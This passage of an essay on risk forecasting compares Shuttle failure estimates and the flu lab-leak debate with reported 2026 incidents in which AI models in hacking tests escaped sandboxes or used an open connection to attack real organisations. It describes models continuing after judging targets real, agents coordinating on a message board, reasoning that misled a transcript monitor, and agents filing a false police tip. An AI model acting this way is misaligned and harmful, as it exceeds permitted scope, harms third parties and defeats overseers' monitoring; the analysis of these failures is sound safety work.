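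NASA officials had already answered this argument in a 1985 safety analysis. They wrote that the earlier rockets were unmanned, and that with a crew aboard the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be. The officials also wrote that crewed programmes had historically relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman objected that they appealed to history but refused to count failures, and that the engineers' judgment differed greatly from the managers' figure.

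The analysis was done because the Shuttle was due to launch spacecraft carrying plutonium, which an accident could scatter. Jones recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that a first study found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40. NASA then "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the study had gathered failure data and then disregarded it, "apparently per sponsor direction". In its own analysis, NASA's Johnson Space Center estimated the booster failure rate at 1 in 100,000.

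Carrying a crew may make booster failures less likely, because people may inspect joints more carefully when lives depend on them. Feynman had already allowed for such care when he lowered his estimate from 1 in 50 to below 1 in 100. To justify going from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000, NASA needed evidence about 2,000 times as common among boosters that work as among boosters that fail, but its officials offered no measurements.

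The builders of Delta, another American rocket, had much better grounds for saying that theirs was different from earlier rockets. They developed it from Thor, which had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) finds that most of the hidden faults behind Thor's early failures were gone by Delta's first flight. Even so, the paper's fitted curve for Delta's launches starts at roughly a one in three chance of losing the rocket. Replacing the unreliable parts had reduced the risk by about a third, whereas NASA's managers claimed a reduction of more than 99.9 percent for the Shuttle.

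NASA officials also had evidence from their own boosters that should have worried them. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between booster segments, and an incident chart in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists sealing problems on 14 of the 24 flights before *Challenger*. On one flight, hot gas eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed and there is no safety factor.

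The shuttle's 24 safe returns could not support the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 either. Under the *rule of three*, a statistical rule of thumb, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n* after *n* independent attempts without a failure. For 24 flights that is 1 in 8. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' estimate this way.

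Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of success and protect their funding, or may have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Jones adds that NASA had learned to distrust calculated estimates of risk during the Apollo Moon programme. An analysis had put Apollo's chance of success below 5 percent, and the agency's head stopped such analyses, fearing the numbers could do harm. Apollo then succeeded without losing anyone in space, which was fair evidence against that calculation but no reason to ignore Ullian's count of actual rocket failures.

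### The Shuttle's own record

The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*, a rate of about 1 loss in 68 flights. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100 on every flight, NASA would have had a 39 percent chance of losing two or more. At 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million. The record therefore rules out the managers' estimate, but it is compatible with any constant rate between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 19.

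Only the loss of *Challenger* is relevant to Ullian's booster record. *Columbia* broke up after insulating foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing, and NASA had redesigned the boosters by then. Through *Challenger*'s last flight, 50 boosters had flown and one had failed, which is the same as the 1 in 50 rate for mature rockets. With only one failure, an exact match is partly luck.

NASA later estimated what the risk had been at each stage, using a model informed by 30 years of flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) shows the risk barely improving over the first 25 flights, then falling in steps after major events, and ending almost ten times lower than it began. A press report reproduced by collectSPACE gives the early odds as 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. Benjamin and colleagues, using the published version, give 1 in 12 for the first flight.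 At the press report's odds, NASA should have expected between two and three losses in the first 25 flights, with a 25 percent chance of one or none. The estimates are compatible with what happened, but they come from a model whose builders knew how both Shuttles had been lost.

If they are right, the engineers were also about ten times too optimistic. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed risk analysis before *Challenger* would have found only a fifth of the true risk. Such analyses trace how known component failures combine, but they tend to miss unplanned interactions, such as *Challenger*'s leaking booster burning into the fuel tank or *Columbia*'s fuel tank shedding foam onto the wing.

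NASA again became less cautious after successful flights. According to The New York Times (2005), it estimated the risk at 1 in 50 when flights resumed in 1988, and at 1 in 254 by 1998. But Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk rose by about 80 percent in the late 1990s, because NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris began to hit the spacecraft.

### The dispute over flu research

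Virologists and epidemiologists had a similar argument in 2014 and 2015, about a kind of laboratory accident that is not known to have happened. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, announced that his laboratory had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 kills around 60 percent of people with known infections but does not spread easily between people. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* reports that Fouchier called the new virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He and others argued that such work could help the world prepare for pandemics. In 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the United States paused new funding for such experiments.

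In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause and estimated the risk from outside evidence, using accident reports from American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. From 2004 to 2010, workers caught four infections in laboratories at *biosafety level 3*, the second strictest of four levels. The reports covered an average of 292 laboratories for seven years, or 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate was about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak, which was between 5 and 60 percent in simple models. This gave a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory did this work.

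A second source gave a higher figure. Staff in the level 3 laboratories of one American research institute caught three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work. That implies a 0.05 to 0.6 percent chance of a pandemic per full-time worker per year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called their calculation illustrative and listed reasons it could be wrong. It might overstate the risk because most of this research is done in laboratories with extra protections, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It might understate the risk because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which lowers the estimated rate for level 3.

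In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier replied that general figures did not describe his facility because "each biosafety laboratory is unique". Flyvbjerg heard the same claim from IT managers, but Fouchier, unlike them, put a number on each difference.

| Step | Effect on the estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses | Fewer than 1 per 70,000 person-years | No viral infections in the American reports |
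| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training, work in pairs | Divide by 10 | Fouchier's assumption |
| Vaccination | Multiply by 0.35 | Efficacy of flu vaccine in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | Multiply by 0.2 | Studies of human and bird flu |
| Infected workers shed less virus because of the vaccine and drugs | Divide chance of spread by 100 | Assumed, with reference to earlier studies |
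| Quarantine | Divide chance of spread by 100 | About 100 contacts in five days reduced to one or none |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | Divide chance of spread by 2 | Assumed, partly from experiments on ferrets |

The first four steps reduce the chance of an infection to about 1 in 10 million per person per year. The last three reduce the chance that an infection spreads, which would otherwise be 5 to 60 percent, to between 2.5 and 30 in a million. Fouchier concluded that in a laboratory with ten staff, an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years. He called the risk negligible because the Earth is only 5 billion years old.

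His estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Vaccine and drug efficacy together account for a factor of 14, and his different way of counting past infections accounts for another factor of 14. The remaining factor of 200,000 comes from the facility, reduced shedding, quarantine and adaptation to ferrets. Nobody had measured how much any of these reduced the risk in his laboratory.

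### Which differences hold up

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby first objected to Fouchier's count of viral infections. They knew of no evidence that level 3 laboratories working on bacteria have more accidents than those working on viruses. Fouchier had also removed the bacterial infections from the count but left the bacterial laboratories' working time in the total, which makes any rate look lower. And by the rule of three, zero infections in 70,000 person-years is consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 70,000, three times Fouchier's limit. Outside the United States, infections had occurred in high-containment laboratories in several countries, and Undark counts at least five escapes of SARS viruses in 20 years.

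The equipment is a better argument. Ordinary level 3 laboratories use cabinets with open fronts. At Erasmus MC, staff reached through fitted gloves into airtight boxes, which were kept at lower pressure than the room so that any leak would draw air inwards. American and Dutch inspectors visited the facility. The difference in equipment is real and directly affects how a worker might inhale a virus, but the size of its effect is unknown. Fouchier acknowledged that no exact figures existed for the effect of individual safety measures and assumed that together they reduced the risk by at least a factor of 10. Lipsitch and Inglesby called this arbitrary, though they agreed that the measures deserved some credit and wanted impartial assessors to decide how much. Three months later, in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) accepted that the factor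 was an assumption and needed further analysis.

Better cabinets also can't prevent some accidents. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent material out of a high-containment laboratory, wrongly believing it was harmless or free of a dangerous flu virus. Anyone who opens such a sample elsewhere has none of the original laboratory's protections. Fouchier replied that these incidents had not led to infections and that he couldn't see how they affected his calculation. But they show a possible route to infection that he left out of his calculation.

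Vaccination is the difference for which Fouchier had the best evidence. He had tested his staff's antibodies against H5N1, and even the lowest level was four times what experts generally accept as protection against seasonal flu. But many of the workers counted in the general 0.2 percent rate had also received vaccines or prompt treatment for the pathogens they handled, so Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that Fouchier was counting some of the benefit twice. They also pointed out, and Fouchier later conceded, that some of these experiments used flu strains for which no licensed vaccine existed.

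His claim about ferrets was harder to reconcile with the purpose of the research. Virologists had justified the experiments by arguing that spread between ferrets helps to predict a virus's danger to people. If it is a poor predictor, the experiments are safer but also less useful. The claim matters more to the case for the research than to the risk estimate, which it changed by only a factor of 2.

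### Safeguards that fail together

Fouchier multiplied his factors, which is correct only if the safeguards fail independently of one another. But antiviral treatment and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing that a worker has been exposed, so one oversight can cause both to fail.

Suppose 100 exposures would each infect a worker without treatment, and staff notice 90 of them. Drugs that work 80 percent of the time prevent 72 of those infections and leave 18. The ten unnoticed exposures all cause infections. Quarantine then makes the 18 infections a hundred times less dangerous but doesn't affect the other ten. About 10 percent of the original danger remains. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.01, as Fouchier's method does, gives 0.2 percent, which is about 50 times too low. A better drug would hardly help, because almost all the remaining danger comes from exposures that nobody noticed.

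One in ten may be generous. Lipsitch and Inglesby quote a review that found no identifiable direct cause for most laboratory infections and suggested that many failures go unnoticed. They also thought that vaccines and drugs would together reduce infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, but only if staff caught the infection early and the drugs worked on the altered virus. A worker who becomes infected despite vaccination is more likely than colleagues to be someone in whom the vaccine failed, so the vaccine may not reduce the amount of virus this worker sheds either.

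The Shuttle had the same problem with its backups. Its four main computers were identical and ran the same program, so a mistake in the program could have affected all four. NASA guarded against this with a fifth, independent computer and a separate team that tried to find faults in the software, and Feynman rated this work very highly. He was less impressed by the sensors. Some temperature sensors had failed repeatedly, and NASA was still using them 18 months later, when two failed at once and it had to call off a launch. Two sensors that each fail on one launch attempt in 100 would fail together on only one in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but could do so much more often if they shared a fault.

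Almost all laboratory safeguards can fail through human error, because they rely on people to follow procedures, respond to alarms and report accidents. Ritterson and Casagrande wrote a risk assessment that the US government commissioned from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and they explain its limits in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*. They judged human error to be the largest part of laboratory risk. In one of their scenarios, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to the alarm for a failed exhaust fan than the fan was to fail. Because they found so little data on such errors in laboratories, they borrowed rates from aerospace and nuclear power, and felt they could compare the risks of different experiments but not give a reliable absolute risk.

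The assessment did contain some absolute figures, according to Undark. It estimated that there would be an accidental infection from an American flu or coronavirus laboratory every 3 to 8.5 years, with about a 1 in 250 chance of leading to a pandemic. That chance is at least 12 times lower than the one Lipsitch and Inglesby used and at least 130 times higher than Fouchier's. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different viruses and laboratories, but it suggests that both sides' estimates may have been very inaccurate.

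An extremely low estimate can also be wrong because its author made a mistake in the method, a problem on which Lipsitch and Inglesby cite work by Toby Ord and colleagues. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's method is badly wrong, and that the true risk in that case is the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, 0.01 percent per year. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 10 million per year, over 3,000 times his highest estimate of once in 33 billion years. Nobody can be sure enough of a calculation like this to justify a figure that low.

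### Why the absence of a pandemic settles little

The *Challenger* accident alone was strong evidence against the risk estimate from NASA's managers. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100,000, as they estimated, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 0.025 percent. If it was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, the chance was 22 percent, almost 900 times as high. Every launch was public, so the number of flights was certain and nobody could overlook a loss.

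The same comparison for the flu experiments requires the number of laboratory-years. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, assumed 30 laboratories working for ten years, although Fouchier replied that just over a handful had done such work. Even over Klotz's 300 laboratory-years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest rate gives a 74 percent chance of no pandemic and their lowest gives 97 percent, while Fouchier's rate makes it almost certain that there would be none. The absence of a pandemic therefore favours his estimate only slightly, since it is less than 1.4 times as likely under his rate as under their highest. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic, or a century of work by 30 laboratories.

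A pandemic might not settle the matter either, because its origin could be disputed. Some researchers attribute a 1977 flu epidemic to a laboratory accident. Fouchier answered that nobody knows what happened, and that flu research at the time used little containment anyway.

Infections among laboratory workers would be much more informative. The chance of at least one over the same 300 laboratory-years is 45 percent at the general rate of 0.2 percent a year, but 0.03 percent at Fouchier's rate for his own facility. A single infection in a laboratory with his precautions would be about 1,500 times as likely at the general rate as at his. Fouchier reported that a decade of transmission studies on many kinds of flu virus had produced no recorded infections. This record slightly favours his estimate, and a forecaster could combine it with the general rate, but it is only as reliable as the reporting.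 Lipsitch and Inglesby considered under-reporting normal in most countries and cited a review that had singled out the Netherlands for poor surveillance. In 2017 Ritterson and Casagrande wrote that the United States still had no comprehensive system for tracking accidents or near misses in such laboratories.

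## The 2026 cybersecurity tests in which AI models broke into real systems

AI developers have far more records to draw on than flu researchers, who had few records of laboratory accidents. Software logs almost everything a model does during a test, but developers have to read the logs to learn from them. When developers read their logs more closely in the summer of 2026, they found that models had broken into real organisations' systems, in some cases months earlier.

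The models were taking tests of hacking skill, which developers run before release to decide what protections a model needs. In a common type, *capture the flag*, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Developers switch off the protections that would stop a customer from using the model this way, because they want to measure everything it can do. Safety then depends on the *sandbox*, an isolated set of computers that should keep the model from reaching real systems. Anyone who starts such a test is forecasting that the sandbox will contain the model, or that the model will do no harm if it gets out.

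### What developers could have known before July

Some security firms had already seen AI agents, programs that act on computers by themselves, go beyond their tests. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that in 2019 a prototype from the firm Horizon3.ai got out of a co-founder's home network and began scanning other systems. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that staff at another firm, Xbow, forgot to switch on the safeguards for a laboratory test around the end of 2025, and the agent broke into a system and stole credentials. But Xbow described its case on 22 July 2026, after the first big disclosure by an AI developer, and Horizon3.ai's chief executive told Axios about the 2019 case that August. A developer who relied on public reports would probably have missed these cases, but might have heard about them by asking such firms what usually goes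 wrong.

One escape was public knowledge. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to the AI Incident Database's *Cybersecurity* page, researchers told an early version of the model to get out of a sandbox and contact one of them. It did, and later posted details of its escape on several public websites. The Next Web published *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) on 8 April, so rivals very likely knew about the escape.

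The case showed that a model could escape and that a leading developer's sandbox could fail. Rivals' one good reason to discount it was that the researchers had told the model to escape, so it wasn't evidence that a model would try to get out unasked.

In May METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its Frontier Risk Report after examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the "ability and motive" to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. Models from all four companies later turned out to have entered real systems. But METR's warning was about agents the companies used for their own work, so a reader could easily have thought it didn't apply to a sealed test run by an outside firm.

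Anthropic responded to what it had seen in its own models with a company-wide effort to harden its defences, which began in early April and is described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and used its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes. Anthropic later wrote that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, although the April escape had happened in an evaluation. OpenAI, Google and Meta are not known to have checked their cybersecurity tests in response to the system card or METR's report, though they may have done so privately.

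### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had better evidence in its own logs than any rival could have given it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal software service. On 26 May an agent reached the internet, which it was not supposed to be able to do. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May.

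A month later, on 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the agents' improvised message board, and those on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. The security team rebuilt it with tighter controls, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access, and by 11 July they were inside the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July, after a new alert.

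OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. This resembles the textbook team, where Fox knew the relevant history but nobody connected it to the forecast. On 27 June, by contrast, staff looked at the evidence and judged it tolerable, for reasons that are not public. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but says this is clear with hindsight. A fair judgment would depend on how many harmless alerts the same staff were handling.

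These failures make it harder to attribute a developer's neglect of outside evidence to resistance to outsiders. An organisation that can overlook warnings in its own logs may overlook a rival's accident for the same ordinary reasons, such as divided responsibilities and too many alerts.

### How the news travelled

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had escaped a "highly isolated environment" and broken into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a test. It called the incident "unprecedented". Axios reports that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident". No one at Anthropic then knew that the company's own models had been breaking into real systems since January.

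Two days later Anthropic began to search its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Staff found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day, 24 July, they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had entered the systems of three organisations.

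All three incidents happened in tests built by an outside firm, Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left a connection open. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

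On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during one of Irregular's tests and broken into a real website, as OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August. Irregular almost certainly found this case because of Anthropic's review, since neither company had known about the wrong setting before then. Anthropic had begun that review because OpenAI disclosed the first accident.

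The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, later reported a case from its own tests. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's running list, includes another case, which Meta confirmed on 5 August. Google confirmed three more in September.

| Developer | Who ran or built the test | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
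|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Its own security alert on 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Irregular | Its own review, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July, and 9 September for a fourth case |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | AISI | AISI told OpenAI on 3 August | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular | Meta's August statement did not say | 5 August |
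| Google | Irregular | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

### A test with the internet left on

AISI started its test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, and deliberately gave the agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute uses permissive conditions to find out what models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. Internet access let the agents find their own tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack, but didn't explain how the agents could use the real internet.

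On 28 July staff noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as the institute knows, nobody was harmed.

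CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying that it had not anticipated behaviour of this severity. It could have anticipated the frequency from its own figures. On 21 July it had reported that every model it tested sometimes cheated on cybersecurity evaluations by taking prohibited or out-of-scope actions. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. At those rates, between 10 and 15 of the 122 runs would include a forbidden action, and 10 did. The match is partly luck, since the earlier figures cover different tests and an older Anthropic model. They also gave little indication of how serious the actions would be, because cheating inside a simulation harms nobody.

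OpenAI had announced that its models broke out of a sandbox and then attacked an outside company in pursuit of a better result. The attack was more relevant to a test with internet access, like the institute's, than to a sealed one. Staff at the institute could have concluded that the case didn't apply to them because their agents had no sandbox to break out of, but that difference concerns only how a model gets out. It is not known whether anyone there considered postponing the test, and four days is a short time to change a routine evaluation.

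### "Otherwise quite different"

At the end of its 30 July post, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report, then gave four reasons why its own incidents were "otherwise quite different". A good reason for setting aside a rival's accident must concern the cause, and someone must have checked it. These accidents had two causes, a way out of the test and the model's use of it to attack someone.

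Anthropic first pointed out that it had found the incidents by searching its own records, before the affected organisations noticed anything. The company deserves credit for the search, but the search does not explain why the incidents happened. They had also gone undetected for months, whereas OpenAI's staff traced the Hugging Face intrusion to their models within about ten days.

Anthropic's next reason was that Claude had used an open connection, while OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw. This difference bears on the cause, and Anthropic had checked it with Irregular. It also changes the remedy, because a stronger sandbox doesn't help if somebody has left it open. But it is a poor reason for confidence, because a model can use an open connection even if it is far less capable than one that can escape a well-built sandbox. Anthropic had found a real difference that could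 just as well mean more risk, as had the IT managers who said their projects were unlike bridges.

Anthropic also considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". *Alignment* is the extent to which a model behaves as its developers intend, and the *harness* is the software around the model. Anthropic argued that the models believed the real systems were part of the simulation because they had been told they had no internet access. The difference matters because a model that attacks a real system by mistake needs clearer instructions, whereas one that attacks knowingly needs different training. But the evidence for Anthropic's explanation was the models' own written reasoning, some of which suggested otherwise. In all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real system and carried on.

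Anthropic noted that its most recent model had stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The company warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, but it counted the model's decision to stop among the facts that gave it "cautious optimism".

### How Anthropic's account changed

On 31 August Anthropic attributed the incidents to an operational failure and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. On 9 September it judged the behaviour misaligned and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

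Experiments had changed the company's view. Researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, edited the evidence they saw and watched what they did. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model more often acknowledged that its actions might do harm, but still acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to interpret them as signs that the system was real.

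When researchers applied the same method to the newest model, it continued the attack in most reruns, so its encouraging decision to stop in the original test may have been luck. The results for Opus 4.7 were somewhat better. It had assumed that it was allowed to attack the real company, and it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic's tests did support one of its July claims, that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Its filters for cyberattacks would have stopped the activity in all three transcripts. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when researchers removed the reasoning. The model's statements that everything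 was simulated had misled the monitor, much as they had misled the company in its first analysis.

Anthropic's early mistake came from a reasonable wish to disclose quickly, and the company had labelled the July post as its current understanding. Waiting six weeks for experiments would have left Irregular's other clients uninformed. But Anthropic could have published the facts on 30 July and left the cause open. Instead it offered an explanation that favoured its models before running the experiments that could test it.

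By September, the differences between the two companies' incidents had narrowed. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had concluded its own incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Both companies' models had also gone outside the test instead of giving up on tasks they couldn't complete as set, which neither the software flaw nor the open connection explains. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, the model looked elsewhere after failing to reach its intended target.

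The incidents still differed in that OpenAI's agents worked together, while each of Anthropic's models worked alone. Anthropic also found no sign that its models had tried to hide what they did. Whether models cooperate or hide their actions affects how much damage they could do and how soon staff would notice. Anthropic supported both claims about its models with a search of its records, and it signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

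### What Anthropic did with OpenAI's evidence

Like Anthropic, the factory workers who dismissed the overseas fire cited differences, but they began no wider review. Anthropic had carried out a review before it cited any. One difference it cited was that no model had broken out of a sealed sandbox in the incidents it reported. The company still wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had shown the need for stronger sandboxes, and it moved its high-risk internal tests to more secure ones.

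Anthropic also tested whether its models would do what OpenAI's had done. Researchers simulated the Hugging Face attack with easy steps, so that the test measured willingness more than skill. None of the eight production models they tried carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38 percent of runs. This supports the claim "our models are different" much better than an assurance would. It also suggests that training which rewards such shortcuts is a cause, since OpenAI had found that its own training sometimes did so. But a simulation can mislead in either direction, because models sometimes recognise that they are in one.

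In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time.

The investigation also revealed an earlier forecast that had been wrong. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises meant to teach the model to accept limits. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version, and now calls the decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Anthropic's tests before release had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no solution within the rules.

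### Google's and Meta's explanations

Irregular told Google in late July that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during tests in May. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the affected companies were told and that the testing procedures have since changed. Google didn't tell the public until 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about the incidents. According to the report that Willison quotes, Google said the incidents hadn't warranted disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had ended each intrusion as soon as it determined the company was real.

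If that account is right, stopping limited the damage, which makes it fair to rate these incidents as less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. But the model stopped only after it had got into a real company's system. Three cases are also too few to show that it reliably stops. A model that stopped only half the time would have a one in eight chance of stopping in all three. Nine days before Google's statement, Anthropic's experiments had shown that a model that stopped once could carry on in most reruns. Google may have run similar experiments, but it told the public only about the three outcomes.

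Google's strongest defence, which it doesn't seem to have made, is that other developers would have learned little from another announcement about how to close the connection. By 5 August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in Irregular's tests, and Irregular knew about the fault. But developers would have learned more about the models, because the announcement would have shown that yet another company's model attacked real systems when it had the chance. Google's silence also made the public record misleading. On 6 August, Willison joked that Gemini needed to catch up with the other companies' models, although Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May.

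Google may have learned everything it needed from Irregular's call and from its rivals' disclosures, and it changed its procedures in response. The evidence against Google concerns a separate question, whether it let others learn from it.

Meta took the opposite approach to Anthropic and stressed how similar its case was to earlier ones. A spokesperson said that its model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Meta also attributed the incident to Irregular's error. The comparison puts the case in the right reference class, but stressing similarity can reassure people as easily as stressing difference. If every company's model does the same thing after a contractor's mistake, the mistake looks like the whole explanation. Anthropic first gave much the same explanation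 and later had to revise it.

### One testing firm, four developers

Models from four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular traced Meta's case to the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that, because of human error, a fictional company in one test had the same name as a real internet address. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described a model that attacked a real organisation because the organisation had the same name as the fictional target. The three developers may have been using the same test.

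The four companies' cases are therefore weak evidence about how often sandboxes fail in general, because all four relied on the same contractor and may have suffered from a single mistake. In the flu laboratories, one unnoticed exposure could likewise defeat two safeguards, drugs and quarantine. The cases are much stronger evidence about the models' behaviour, because the companies had trained their models in different ways and models from all four attacked real organisations when they had an open connection.

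Each developer could have checked the connection, and Anthropic wrote that careful validation beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The company now requires outside testers, before every evaluation, to confirm that the sandbox is sealed and the task is solvable, and to have the model try to get out under close supervision. Time pressure may have discouraged such checks. Chris Canal, chief executive of another testing company, told Axios that evaluators once had about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes have five days.

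A shared contractor can spread lessons between developers quickly, as well as mistakes. Irregular informed OpenAI two days after it heard from Anthropic, without either developer having to publish anything. It could do this because it held test records for several competitors, who couldn't see each other's. On 7 August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quoted Irregular as saying that there were no "current open issues". Later that month, Anthropic found another incident in Irregular's tests, from January. This doesn't contradict the statement, since Irregular may have closed the connection by 7 August, but it shows that finding all the effects of a fault can take longer than fixing it.

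### Incidents that surfaced later

Anthropic had missed the January case because its July search covered only the tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found the remaining transcripts while preparing records for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for closer review. It found no further incidents as serious as the four it knew about.

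In October, Anthropic disclosed milder incidents that happened outside its hacking tests. One model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, sources told The New York Times.

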